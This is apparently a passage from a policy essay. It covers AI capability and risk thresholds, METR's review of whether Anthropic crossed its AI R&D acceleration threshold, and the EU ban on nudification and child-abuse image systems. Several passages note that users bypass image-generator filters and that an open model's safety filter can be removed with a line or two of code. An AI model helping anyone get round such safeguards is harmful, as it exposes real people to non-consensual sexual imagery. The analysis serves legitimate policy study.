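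So a model that reaches this threshold gets more protection, and two people at the company that built it decide whether the protection is enough. The other two leading Western developers attach somewhat different consequences to their thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two levels. OpenAI said that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open up new ones. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "critical capability levels" and calls for a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

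| Framework | More safeguards | A pause | Never building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes, at every threshold | Required only in certain situations, such as a clear lead over competitors | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Before release at High, and during development too at Critical | At Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes, backed by a safety case | Release waits until a company body accepts the safety case | No |

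None of the three companies names a capability that it will never build. OpenAI's Critical level comes closest. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model then unreleased. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework. The company paused some of its training for two weeks and has since released Astra.

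There may be good reasons for the rewriting, since most of the document dated from 2023, before anyone had seen a model like Astra. But if the organisers of a drug trial revised their stopping rule as bad results came in, they would find it hard to persuade anyone that the rule had worked.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a proxy for harm, which is what people actually care about. A model that can explain how to make a weapon causes no harm if nobody asks it to, or if its safeguards block every request. Koessler and colleagues therefore compare capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which limit harm directly. Under a risk threshold, for example, a model might not be allowed to raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They propose first deciding how much risk is acceptable,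 then working out what level of capability would exceed it.

An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a regulator will accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Ten groups attempt one each year, and without the model each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. Let *p* be a group's chance of success with the model's full help, and *s* the share of that help that the safeguards block. The added risk per year is then about

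10 × (*p* − 0.00001) × (1 − *s*).

With no safeguards, the total stays within the limit only if *p* is at most 0.00002, so the model may at most double a group's chances. If the safeguards block 90 per cent of the help, *p* can rise to 0.00011, eleven times the original chance. Evaluators then have to work out what test score corresponds to a doubling, and that score becomes the capability threshold for a model without safeguards.

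The limit in this example depends on estimates that may be wrong. If a hundred groups are trying instead of ten, an unprotected model can be allowed to raise each group's chances by only a tenth as much. Governments have most of the information about the groups and companies have most of it about the models, so neither is well placed to estimate both. Koessler and colleagues regard the unreliability of such estimates as the main objection to risk thresholds. Disasters of this kind are rare, past incidents offer little data, and researchers poorly understand why AI systems fail.

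They still see several advantages in risk thresholds. Because a risk threshold concerns harm to the public, it does not restrict a capability that turns out to be harmless. It lets a company compare dangers as different as cyberattacks and pathogens in one unit, such as expected deaths, and spend its safety budget accordingly. A company that has committed to a limit is also more likely to act on an estimate of high risk than one that only commissions estimates. Since the limit doesn't specify which safeguards to use, developers can look for cheaper or better ones.

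Koessler and colleagues also argue that thresholds guard against motivated reasoning. A company that has just spent heavily on a model has an incentive to conclude that its risk is acceptable. If the limit is fixed beforehand, the company can't decide afterwards how much risk is acceptable. But they acknowledge that a fixed limit also gives the company a reason to produce a lower estimate, and this is easy to do when the estimate depends on expert guesses. They suggest bringing in outside assessors, or asking different people to estimate each step of an attack so that nobody controls the total.

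The other two objections they address are that a general-purpose technology has too many uses for anyone to foresee, and that people disagree about how much risk is acceptable. They answer the first by saying that regulators can specify which harms count, much as courts limit what someone is liable for. They answer the second by saying that companies already decide implicitly how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model, so it would be better to start arguing about it openly.

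Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. Until risk estimates improve, they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. Since they favour thresholds, this is a considerable concession to the second view. Risk thresholds address what matters but are too uncertain to be decisive, while capability thresholds, which evaluators can measure more reliably, are only a proxy for risk.

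### One in a billion

Aviation has perhaps the best-known risk threshold. Under guidance from the American regulator, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Engineers can work with this number because they know how often pumps and valves fail. If a control system fails once in 100,000 hours and an independent backup fails at the same rate, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in ten billion, a tenth of the limit.

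The figure comes from the record of aircraft already in service. Regulators observed about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed a tenth of them to faults in the aircraft's systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, which gave a limit of one per ten million flight-hours for all such faults. They then assumed that an aircraft might have about a hundred potentially catastrophic faults and divided the limit by a hundred, which gave one per billion flight-hours for each fault.

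So the calculation starts from a level of danger that passengers and governments had already accepted in return for air travel. A manufacturer can use the threshold to find out whether a new airliner is safe enough, but it would not help a society decide whether it wanted people to fly.

Industries also disagree on how much risk to allow once they have accepted an activity. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, a British safety commission considered a likelihood of one in a million per year acceptable. For tunnels and fixed installations, the Swiss environment office required one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Differences in measurement can't explain a gap that large. Somebody had to decide how much the activity was worth and how much to spend on making it safer.

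Maritime regulators tried to make that decision systematically. They divided airlines' revenue, as a measure of economic benefit, by the number of deaths aviation caused, and applied the same ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out benefits such as scientific discoveries. The method would also leave out the objection that some capabilities should not be sold at any price.

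### Who chooses the threshold

European law leaves the choice to the companies, within limits. Under the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a provider that signs up must write and justify its own criteria for accepting systemic risks. It must divide each risk into measurable tiers based on what models can do, include at least one tier that its model has not yet reached, and allow a safety margin. If a risk is unacceptable by these criteria, the provider must reduce it, for instance by restricting the model, delaying its release or withdrawing it.

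This is firmer than the Seoul promise, because the provider has to explain itself to the Commission's AI Office. But no one in public office has said how much risk is too much. A provider that sets a generous limit and defends it competently has done much of what the code requires.

The frameworks are vaguer than one might expect after so many public promises. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al.) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. The paper gives a score, supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

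Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 per cent, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible demands don't fully explain the low marks. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would tolerate, which is the most relevant result for the second view. Most companies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues also found phrases like "may consider" attached to important steps, including pauses in development.

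The assessors who gave these scores work for SaferAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter risk management, and they had to use their judgement. They scored what companies had written, not what they did. They also looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality, so a company could raise its mark by stating a precise limit that was far too lax. Anthropic and others have since changed their frameworks. Still, the study makes it hard to maintain that the companies have already decided which result means they should stop, because for most of them an outsider could not say what that result would look like.

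Regulators are still starting to rely on these documents. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for large developers that violate their own frameworks, although what counts as a violation is legally unclear. Such fines could make thresholds harder to drop, but they could also encourage companies to write thresholds that they can't violate.

### The threshold that Anthropic reached

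On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met one of the most serious thresholds in its policy. The threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. If models help build better models, which then help build even better ones, dangerous capabilities of every kind could arrive before anyone has prepared for them.

Under the policy, Anthropic can reach this threshold in either of two ways. The first is if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which requires the company to "observe or expect" progress in AI capabilities at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing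 the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' worth of progress in one. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain. At double the rate, the gain in a year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. That is much more demanding than doubling each researcher's output, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas.

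An earlier wording of the threshold could have meant either researchers' productivity or the overall rate of progress, until Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant the rate of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' work perhaps tenfold to double overall progress, and reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelvefold. If the threshold had referred to researchers' productivity, the company would probably have passed it before November.

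#### What METR found

By then outsiders had been questioning the company's assessments for months. In May, the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and coarse to show much about the overall risk.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic said that acceleration was still below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, in which the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one set of figures in it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic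 risk from the mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that they had not.

METR also carried out a longer investigation inside the company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models.

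Its main published measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR judged overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

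The threshold was a factor of two, and the confidence interval extends well above and below it. So after eleven weeks of unusually good access, the best public measurement could not show whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, read the same report and concluded that it had.

Readers can't settle the disagreement for themselves, because much of the evidence is secret. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Even the published trend depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could still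 argue for a single jump with no lasting change in pace.

#### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic made its announcement in an amended prospectus for its stock-market listing. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces how the wording changed. In late October the company warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had already happened once, and said it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

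The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment of a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

A sensible reason for acting on expectation is that, as Anthropic told investors, much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time benchmarks show faster progress, the research behind it is months old and the next models are already in training. Waiting for proof would mean responding well after an acceleration had begun. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and Zinner notes that METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen.

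### Whether the threshold decided anything

Under the policy, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research at this threshold and to record all critical AI development work, with AI checking the records for suspicious behavior by staff or other AI systems. It will also assess its models' behavior systematically and try to become better at finding flaws in its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. It will then report on this work, with at least one external reviewer.

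Some of that was already under way. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, and METR had reviewed part of the August report before the company announced that it had met the threshold. In the prospectus, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications and would report further. Three weeks later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next, and would delay training one by at least six weeks (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). Neither step is on the policy's list for this threshold.

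The policy does contain stricter recommendations. At this threshold, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that even a hostile state could not use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. But Anthropic addresses those recommendations to the industry and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too, it promises to delay development until it can make such an argument. Several companies are so close in capability that these conditions may never be met.

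Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 barred the company from releasing or even storing a model that needed its third level of safeguards until those safeguards were in place, though it allowed temporary measures while the company caught up. Anthropic dropped promises of this kind, which applied regardless of what competitors did, when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

On this evidence, the threshold worked as an alarm. It gave Anthropic a reason to tell investors something they would want to know, and it probably added to the pressure for the measures that followed. But it did not determine whether the company should build AI that accelerates AI research, because no outcome in the policy meant not building it. Reaching the finding also took a good deal of judgement, since someone at Anthropic had to decide what the company expected, whether AI was plausibly the cause,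 and whether the trend was likely to continue.

Defenders of the policy have a serious reply, which begins with competition. Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped while the others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its chance to do useful safety research. It concedes that this situation has not yet arisen. But every developer can make the same argument at the same time. Koessler and colleagues warned in 2024 that companies could each behave recklessly partly because they expect their rivals to.

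A second reply is that critics have misread what the thresholds were for. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected people to be upset by the move away from "hard commitments". He pointed out that Anthropic could always revise its policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That is a fair account of the history, but it doesn't help defend the view that thresholds decide, because a company that can rewrite its rule for stopping has not committed itself to stop.

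The better defence is that even a soft threshold gives outsiders something to check. Without one, METR could not have said that Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold in July, and the company would have had nothing to confirm or deny in November. People who want firmer rules can cite a real case when they argue for them. The scoring study found ample room for improvement within what companies already do, and a legislature could attach a compulsory halt to a threshold like Anthropic's.

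That would supply the missing consequence, but a halt meant to prevent a model from being built would still have to rest on forecasts. When the forecasts are as uncertain as METR's measurement, and large sums depend on whether the answer is above or below two, the people who apply the rule will have to use judgement however precisely the legislature has written it. Anthropic does not think developers should be those people, and writes in its policy that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to determine which companies must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough.

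## The case for judging uses and safeguards, and the EU ban on nudification systems

Most abilities are dual-use, meaning that they serve both good and bad ends. An image generator that has learned what a naked body looks like can illustrate an anatomy textbook, but it can also make a fake nude of a stranger from her holiday photographs. Supporters of the third view therefore think lawmakers should judge uses and safeguards rather than abilities, and many add that anyone who wants a ban should have to show that it is needed.

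The European Union had to decide how far to follow this advice when it added the two newest prohibitions to the AI Act. One targets nudification systems, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude, and the other systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Both prohibitions depend partly on a system's purpose and partly on its safeguards.

### Who has to prove what

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, argues in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that people should be free to experiment with new technologies by default, and that governments should intervene beforehand only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. He contrasts this with the precautionary principle, under which inventors must show that a product is safe before they sell it. His main worry is that lawmakers who plan for the worst cases may prevent the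 best outcomes without the public ever learning what it missed. When harm does occur, he would rather rely on courts, existing consumer law, education and changing social habits than on prior approval.

This argument directly answers people who want society to decide before testing because they fear that a technology will become too entrenched to refuse. Thierer worries that nobody will have reason to revisit an early refusal, since a banned technology produces no evidence in its favour. The American rider on embryo editing fits his description quite well, because it stops the regulator from receiving the applications that might lead to such evidence.

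Even if the burden of proof falls on whoever proposes a ban, someone still has to decide how much harm is serious and how strong a case is compelling. Thierer accepts prior restrictions when harm is highly likely, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic. Once classmates have shared a fake nude of a schoolgirl, the harm is immediate and almost impossible to undo, but it is not a catastrophe on the scale he has in mind. By his standard, lawmakers should probably start by punishing the people who make and share the pictures, and leave the software alone.

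Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar position for different reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet, which changes society gradually as people learn to use it. They argue that whether an output is harmful often depends on facts the model does not have. For example, the same request for a persuasive email could come from someone advertising shoes or someone stealing passwords. To try to prevent the theft, a developer would have to make the model refuse a lot of legitimate work, and a determined thief would still find a way around the restriction. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

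Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences downstream of the model, where attacks do their damage. Email providers can filter fraudulent messages and browsers can warn people about fake websites, whether or not a machine wrote the text. They prefer this to keeping powerful models in a few hands, which would need ever more intrusive enforcement as training gets cheaper and would leave society dependent on a small number of companies. A government could still forbid a particular use under their approach, because they object to treating the model as the place where safety has to be secured.

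### Outputs with no lawful use

Their point about missing facts applies well to nude pictures of adults. When a model receives a photograph of a woman and an instruction to remove her clothes, it has no information about whether she agreed. If she did, the picture may be nobody else's business. But no missing fact would make the same request acceptable for a photograph of a child. That request has no benefits to weigh against the harm, and there is no need to wait for more evidence about how people will use the pictures.

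This is the most obvious reply to the use-based view, and a good one, but it concerns outputs rather than abilities. A model that can draw children on a beach and can also draw naked adults may be able to combine the two, even if its developer never trained it on abusive images. To remove that ability, a government would also have to forbid one of the two lawful abilities. It can more easily forbid the output and require the developer to block it.

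Even "no lawful use" is a legal judgement, and countries differ on it. In 2002 the US Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show children but involved no real child. *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) describes how American and British law still differ on AI-generated images. Police and people who test AI systems may also need to produce such material for legitimate reasons, which complicates the British and European rules.

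### Models that nobody can recall

Thierer's preference for correcting problems as they arise depends on someone still being able to correct them. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can quickly add a filter, but a company that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) can't add one to copies people have already downloaded.

The problem is already widespread. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation by the watchdog AI Forensics into image tools on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Seven of the top nine tools would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3 per cent of tools had any moderation. Someone who downloads such a model can run it at home without any company seeing the request.

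Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this supports their case. If copies are already widespread, a rule for model developers will do little about them, and governments would do better to act through app stores, search engines and payment companies. That is reasonable advice for models already in circulation, but it is less persuasive for models that have not been released, because their developers can still choose whether and how to release them.

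### From Grok to a ban

The Commission's November 2025 proposal for the Digital Omnibus contained no new bans. Nudification apps had already been spreading for years, and Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, traces the later ban on them to an initiative by members of the European Parliament. The case that drew the most public attention came early in 2026, when users had Grok, a chatbot built into the social network X, make large numbers of sexualised pictures of people who had not consented, some of them children.

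The AI Act gave those people little protection. Its rules on deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video) dealt with labelling, which does not make a fake nude less humiliating. In a March 2026 letter, the Commission said the existing prohibitions did not cover sexual deepfakes.

Spain had meanwhile proposed a new ban to the other member states. Several of their replies appear in the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Belgium supported the aim, saying the matter required protection in advance, but did not want the ban to delay the rest of the law. Ireland was in favour and asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences. Slovenia warned against duplicating other EU laws. Finland did not support adding prohibited practices to the Omnibus, saying this would slow the legislation and make it less predictable. The four governments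 raised concerns about drafting, overlap and timing, but none defended the apps.

Parliament included a ban in its negotiating position. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits Michael McNamara, the Irish member who steered the Omnibus through Parliament, with leading the effort. Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agreed on a text in May. Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Members were voting on the whole package, including the delays to the high-risk rules, so the abstentions are weak evidence of members' views on the ban. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal in July and gave companies until 2 December to adapt their systems.

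Less than a year passed between the Grok pictures and an enforceable prohibition. Thierer might point out that the law was hardly precautionary, since the harm was visible before anyone legislated. He might still ask why the EU had to ban tools when it could punish the people who misused them.

In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues published *Targeted and Ignored*, for which they searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online, while 22 appeared on "gateway" pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside a politician's name, portrait or biography. Other cases were only traces in search results. Shultz and colleagues argue that existing EU rules apply after the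 harm is done and rely on victims to find and report the images. A ban on the tools is intended to apply earlier.

### What the law now forbids

The European Union added two points to Article 5. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent. Alexandersson (2026) notes in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* that this ban applies even when the children are fictional.

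Lawmakers wrote point (ba) quite narrowly. It does not cover cartoons, physically impossible bodies, or nudes of people who do not exist. Virtual changing rooms and medical simulations remain lawful if they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented. Someone may brighten an existing intimate picture or change its background, but may not make it more revealing.

Many of the Grok requests that led to the ban were for pictures of women in bikinis or underwear, but the ban does not cover partly nude pictures that leave the intimate parts hidden. A system that would put any stranger in a bikini but never show intimate parts would probably be lawful under point (ba).

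A new paragraph 1a limits the ban on supply to two situations. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. In the second, the provider did not intend this, but the system's design, training, capabilities or features make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and correct observed or reported misuse.

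The condition about intended purpose involves little testing. If a website advertises that it can undress anyone from a single photograph, an authority can establish the purpose from the advertisement. The provider cannot defend the product by showing that it works well. It could stay in business if it had a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person in the picture, but it would then lose most of its present customers.

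If intended purpose were the only condition, a provider could avoid the ban by renaming its undressing app a "body editor" and removing the advertisement. The condition about foreseeable outcomes makes this harder. It also covers general image generators and chatbots whose makers never wanted them to produce such pictures. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) describes a similar idea in earlier official guidance, under which providers should not release a system that is "reasonably likely" to serve a prohibited purpose and should guard against foreseeable misuse. That guidance concerned the original bans and, as the European Commission acknowledges, is not binding, whereas the new condition is part of the law.

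The ban on use is narrower, because a deployer breaks it only by using a system to make the forbidden material. A magazine that illustrates gardening articles with a poorly safeguarded model does not violate the Act, even if the model's provider does. Alexandersson's reading that the ban on use also binds private individuals is doubtful, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photograph may therefore be liable under criminal law but not under the AI Act.

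### Testing a general image model

Suppose a company runs a general image model on its website. Users can upload a photograph and describe the change they want. The company forbids sexual pictures of real people and has installed filters. A newspaper reports that users are bypassing the filters, and a market surveillance authority opens a case.

Since the model has an innocent purpose, the authority has to ask whether nude pictures of real people are a foreseeable outcome. It can answer this partly by reading documents. The training data contained nudity, the website accepts photographs of strangers, and other companies have had the same trouble, so the company would find it hard to claim that it was surprised.

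The authority has to test whether the outcome is reproducible. It could recruit 200 consenting volunteers, upload a photograph of each, and try ten common phrasings of the request on each photograph, making 2,000 attempts in total. Suppose 40 of them, or 2 per cent, produce a realistic nude. Even at that low rate, a user who makes 50 attempts has about a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, if each attempt is independent.

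The authority must then decide whether the safeguards are adequate. In recital 12, the European Union lists measures that a provider might take, including cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, screening prompts and outputs, detecting abuse and acting on complaints. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. Because a provider must meet both conditions, it could not excuse poor filters by showing that they were as good as its competitors'. Filters could be poor across the industry, since Köver mentions that people can still get round the blocks that OpenAI and Google place on such prompts.

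The recital gives no figure for a sufficient reduction. Suppose users of this website make 10,000 abusive attempts a day. The table shows what different failure rates would mean.

| Attempts that succeed | Chance of a success in 50 attempts | Forbidden pictures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 64% | 200 |
| 0.2% | 10% | 20 |
| 0.02% | 1% | 2 |

In the bottom row, the website still generates fake nude images of about 730 people a year. An engineer might regard that as an excellent result, since it is a hundred times better than the top row, but someone has to decide whether it is good enough.

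Such low rates are also difficult to measure. If the authority made its 2,000 attempts and none succeeded, it could be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate was below about 0.15 per cent, which could still mean 15 pictures a day. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 0.02 per cent, it would need about 15,000 attempts, all failing. Real users also invent phrasings testers haven't thought of, which is one reason the law requires providers to correct misuse after release.

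Article 5 requires safeguards that reliably prevent the outcome, but its recital accepts safeguards that sufficiently reduce the likelihood of it. Judges use recitals to interpret a law but can't use them to override its articles, and the EU's Court of Justice will have the final word. The Commission published draft guidelines on the day the bans began to apply and invited comments until 8 January 2027, so providers have had to comply without final guidelines for at least the first five weeks.

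Lawmakers made the main value judgement behind the EU ban before anyone ran a test. They decided that sexual pictures of real people made without their consent are abuse, and they did not weigh the benefits to users against the harm to victims. Testing then establishes whether the ban covers a particular system. This requires a smaller value judgement, because the authority has to decide how many failures are too many.

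The division of labour differs from the rules on emotion recognition at work, where no safeguard against anger detection would make the manager's program lawful. It also differs from conformity assessment, because Article 5 does not require anyone to certify a general image model before releasing it. The burden of proof is split between the authority, which has to show that the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, as Thierer would want, and the provider, whose safeguards must "demonstrably" work. A provider without evidence is therefore in a weak position.

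#### Who brings the case

Under the Omnibus, the Commission's AI Office supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, as well as systems inside the largest online platforms. It would therefore probably handle a new case about Grok. National authorities supervise most other systems. Germany's authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, and Köver cites a report that it has received more than 40 new positions for its AI work. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

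A small site run from outside Europe may not worry much about a fine. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU on 3 December. That was the second day of the ban, so the finding shows little about how well the ban will work, but the sites had had four months' notice.

The European Commission has also targeted the services through which people find these tools. On 2 December it announced, in the press release *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, that it had sent questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under a separate law, the Digital Services Act. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend downstream measures of this kind. Shultz and colleagues want more of them, including duties for payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars.

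### Released weights under the ban

The hardest cases will involve downloadable models. The Act normally exempts free and open-source systems from many duties, but Alexandersson points out that the exemption does not cover prohibited systems. A developer who further trains a lawful open model to undress people, or publishes an add-on file that makes it do so, becomes responsible for the result. Köver says the same rule applies to anyone who removes an open model's protections.

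The original developer's obligations are less clear. Article 5 concerns AI systems, and a file of weights is only a component until someone adds software to run it. Alexandersson thinks it is not obvious that publishing the weights alone falls under the ban. Even when a developer releases a complete system, the legal test is whether the forbidden outcome is reproducible without significant technical modification. Anyone could disable the safety filter that came with the original Stable Diffusion, a popular open image model, by editing a line or two of code, which a programmer would not call significant. Retraining the model on thousands of pornographic pictures probably is significant, though add-on files let one person do that work and thousands of others use it.

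A developer who plans to release weights therefore has a reason to focus on measures that are harder to remove. Users can easily discard filters around the model. Taking nude pictures out of the training data makes the model worse at drawing them, and reversing that takes more skill and computing power, at least until someone shares an add-on that does it. Removing the pictures also makes the model worse at drawing bodies for artists and doctors, a drawback that supporters of the use-based view predict.

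When people circumvent the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable given how it distributed the system. The European Union specifically mentions open-source releases in this context. This limit is realistic because nobody can retrieve downloaded copies, but it is also a little perverse, because a provider that has given up control of a model may have to do less about later abuse than one that kept it. Since a release is irreversible, it seems reasonable to ask more of the provider beforehand.

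Köver reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned against making developers of open models liable for every conceivable misuse by strangers, because small research groups could not bear that risk and the market would be left to the few corporations that already dominate it. Narayanan and Kapoor also fear such concentration. The EU accepted much of this reasoning. Shultz and colleagues had already asked in October for the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models.

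### Permission to run the test

The experiment with 200 volunteers works because adults can consent, but nobody can consent to an equivalent experiment for child abuse material, and every successful attempt would create an illegal image. A developer that wants to show its filters work may have to risk committing the crime they are meant to prevent. Otherwise it can test only indirectly, for example by checking whether the model will generate images of naked adults and whether prompts can make it break other rules, then inferring whether it would produce child abuse material.

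British law treats making or possessing a child abuse image as a crime even when a computer generated it, with few defences. Developers therefore could not safely test their own models, and child protection groups mostly had to wait until abusive images were circulating. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI companies and child protection organisations to test whether a model can produce child abuse images. They could also check whether it has protections against extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent.

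That bill is now the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). It is less clear whether anyone can yet test under the scheme, because the government planned for ministers to set the conditions and choose the testers after the law passed. Britain's new offences covering nudification tools are further along. In October 2026 the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gave the police guidance on them. As the title indicates, British law covers people who make these tools as well as those who supply them, whereas the EU ban does not cover development.

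Under the British plan, Parliament can decide that no one should have a machine for producing child abuse images and still allow a few people to test whether a machine is one. Testing needs separate permission, which depends on trust in the testers, secure handling of the images and the welfare of the staff who see them. The plan does not require companies to test. The children's charity NSPCC welcomed the proposal but wanted testing to be compulsory.

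EU law requires safeguards to demonstrably work, which creates a need for evidence, but it leaves the right to gather that evidence to national law. Point (bb) does not apply where a country recognises a "without right" defence, which excuses people who handle such material for a legitimate reason. Recital 13 gives the example of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), from INHOPE, an international network of hotlines for reporting abuse, describes the defence as limited and likewise says it can cover authorised testing.

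A recital cannot create a defence that a country's criminal code does not contain. A provider that sells one model in all 27 member states could therefore be free to test it in one country and risk prosecution for the same test in another. The EU is also revising its criminal law on child sexual abuse. According to INHOPE, Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in June 2026 on rules that address AI systems specifically designed or adapted to produce child sexual abuse material. Both institutions still have to formally adopt the revision, and each country will then have to write it into its own law.

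## The case for judging and testing together

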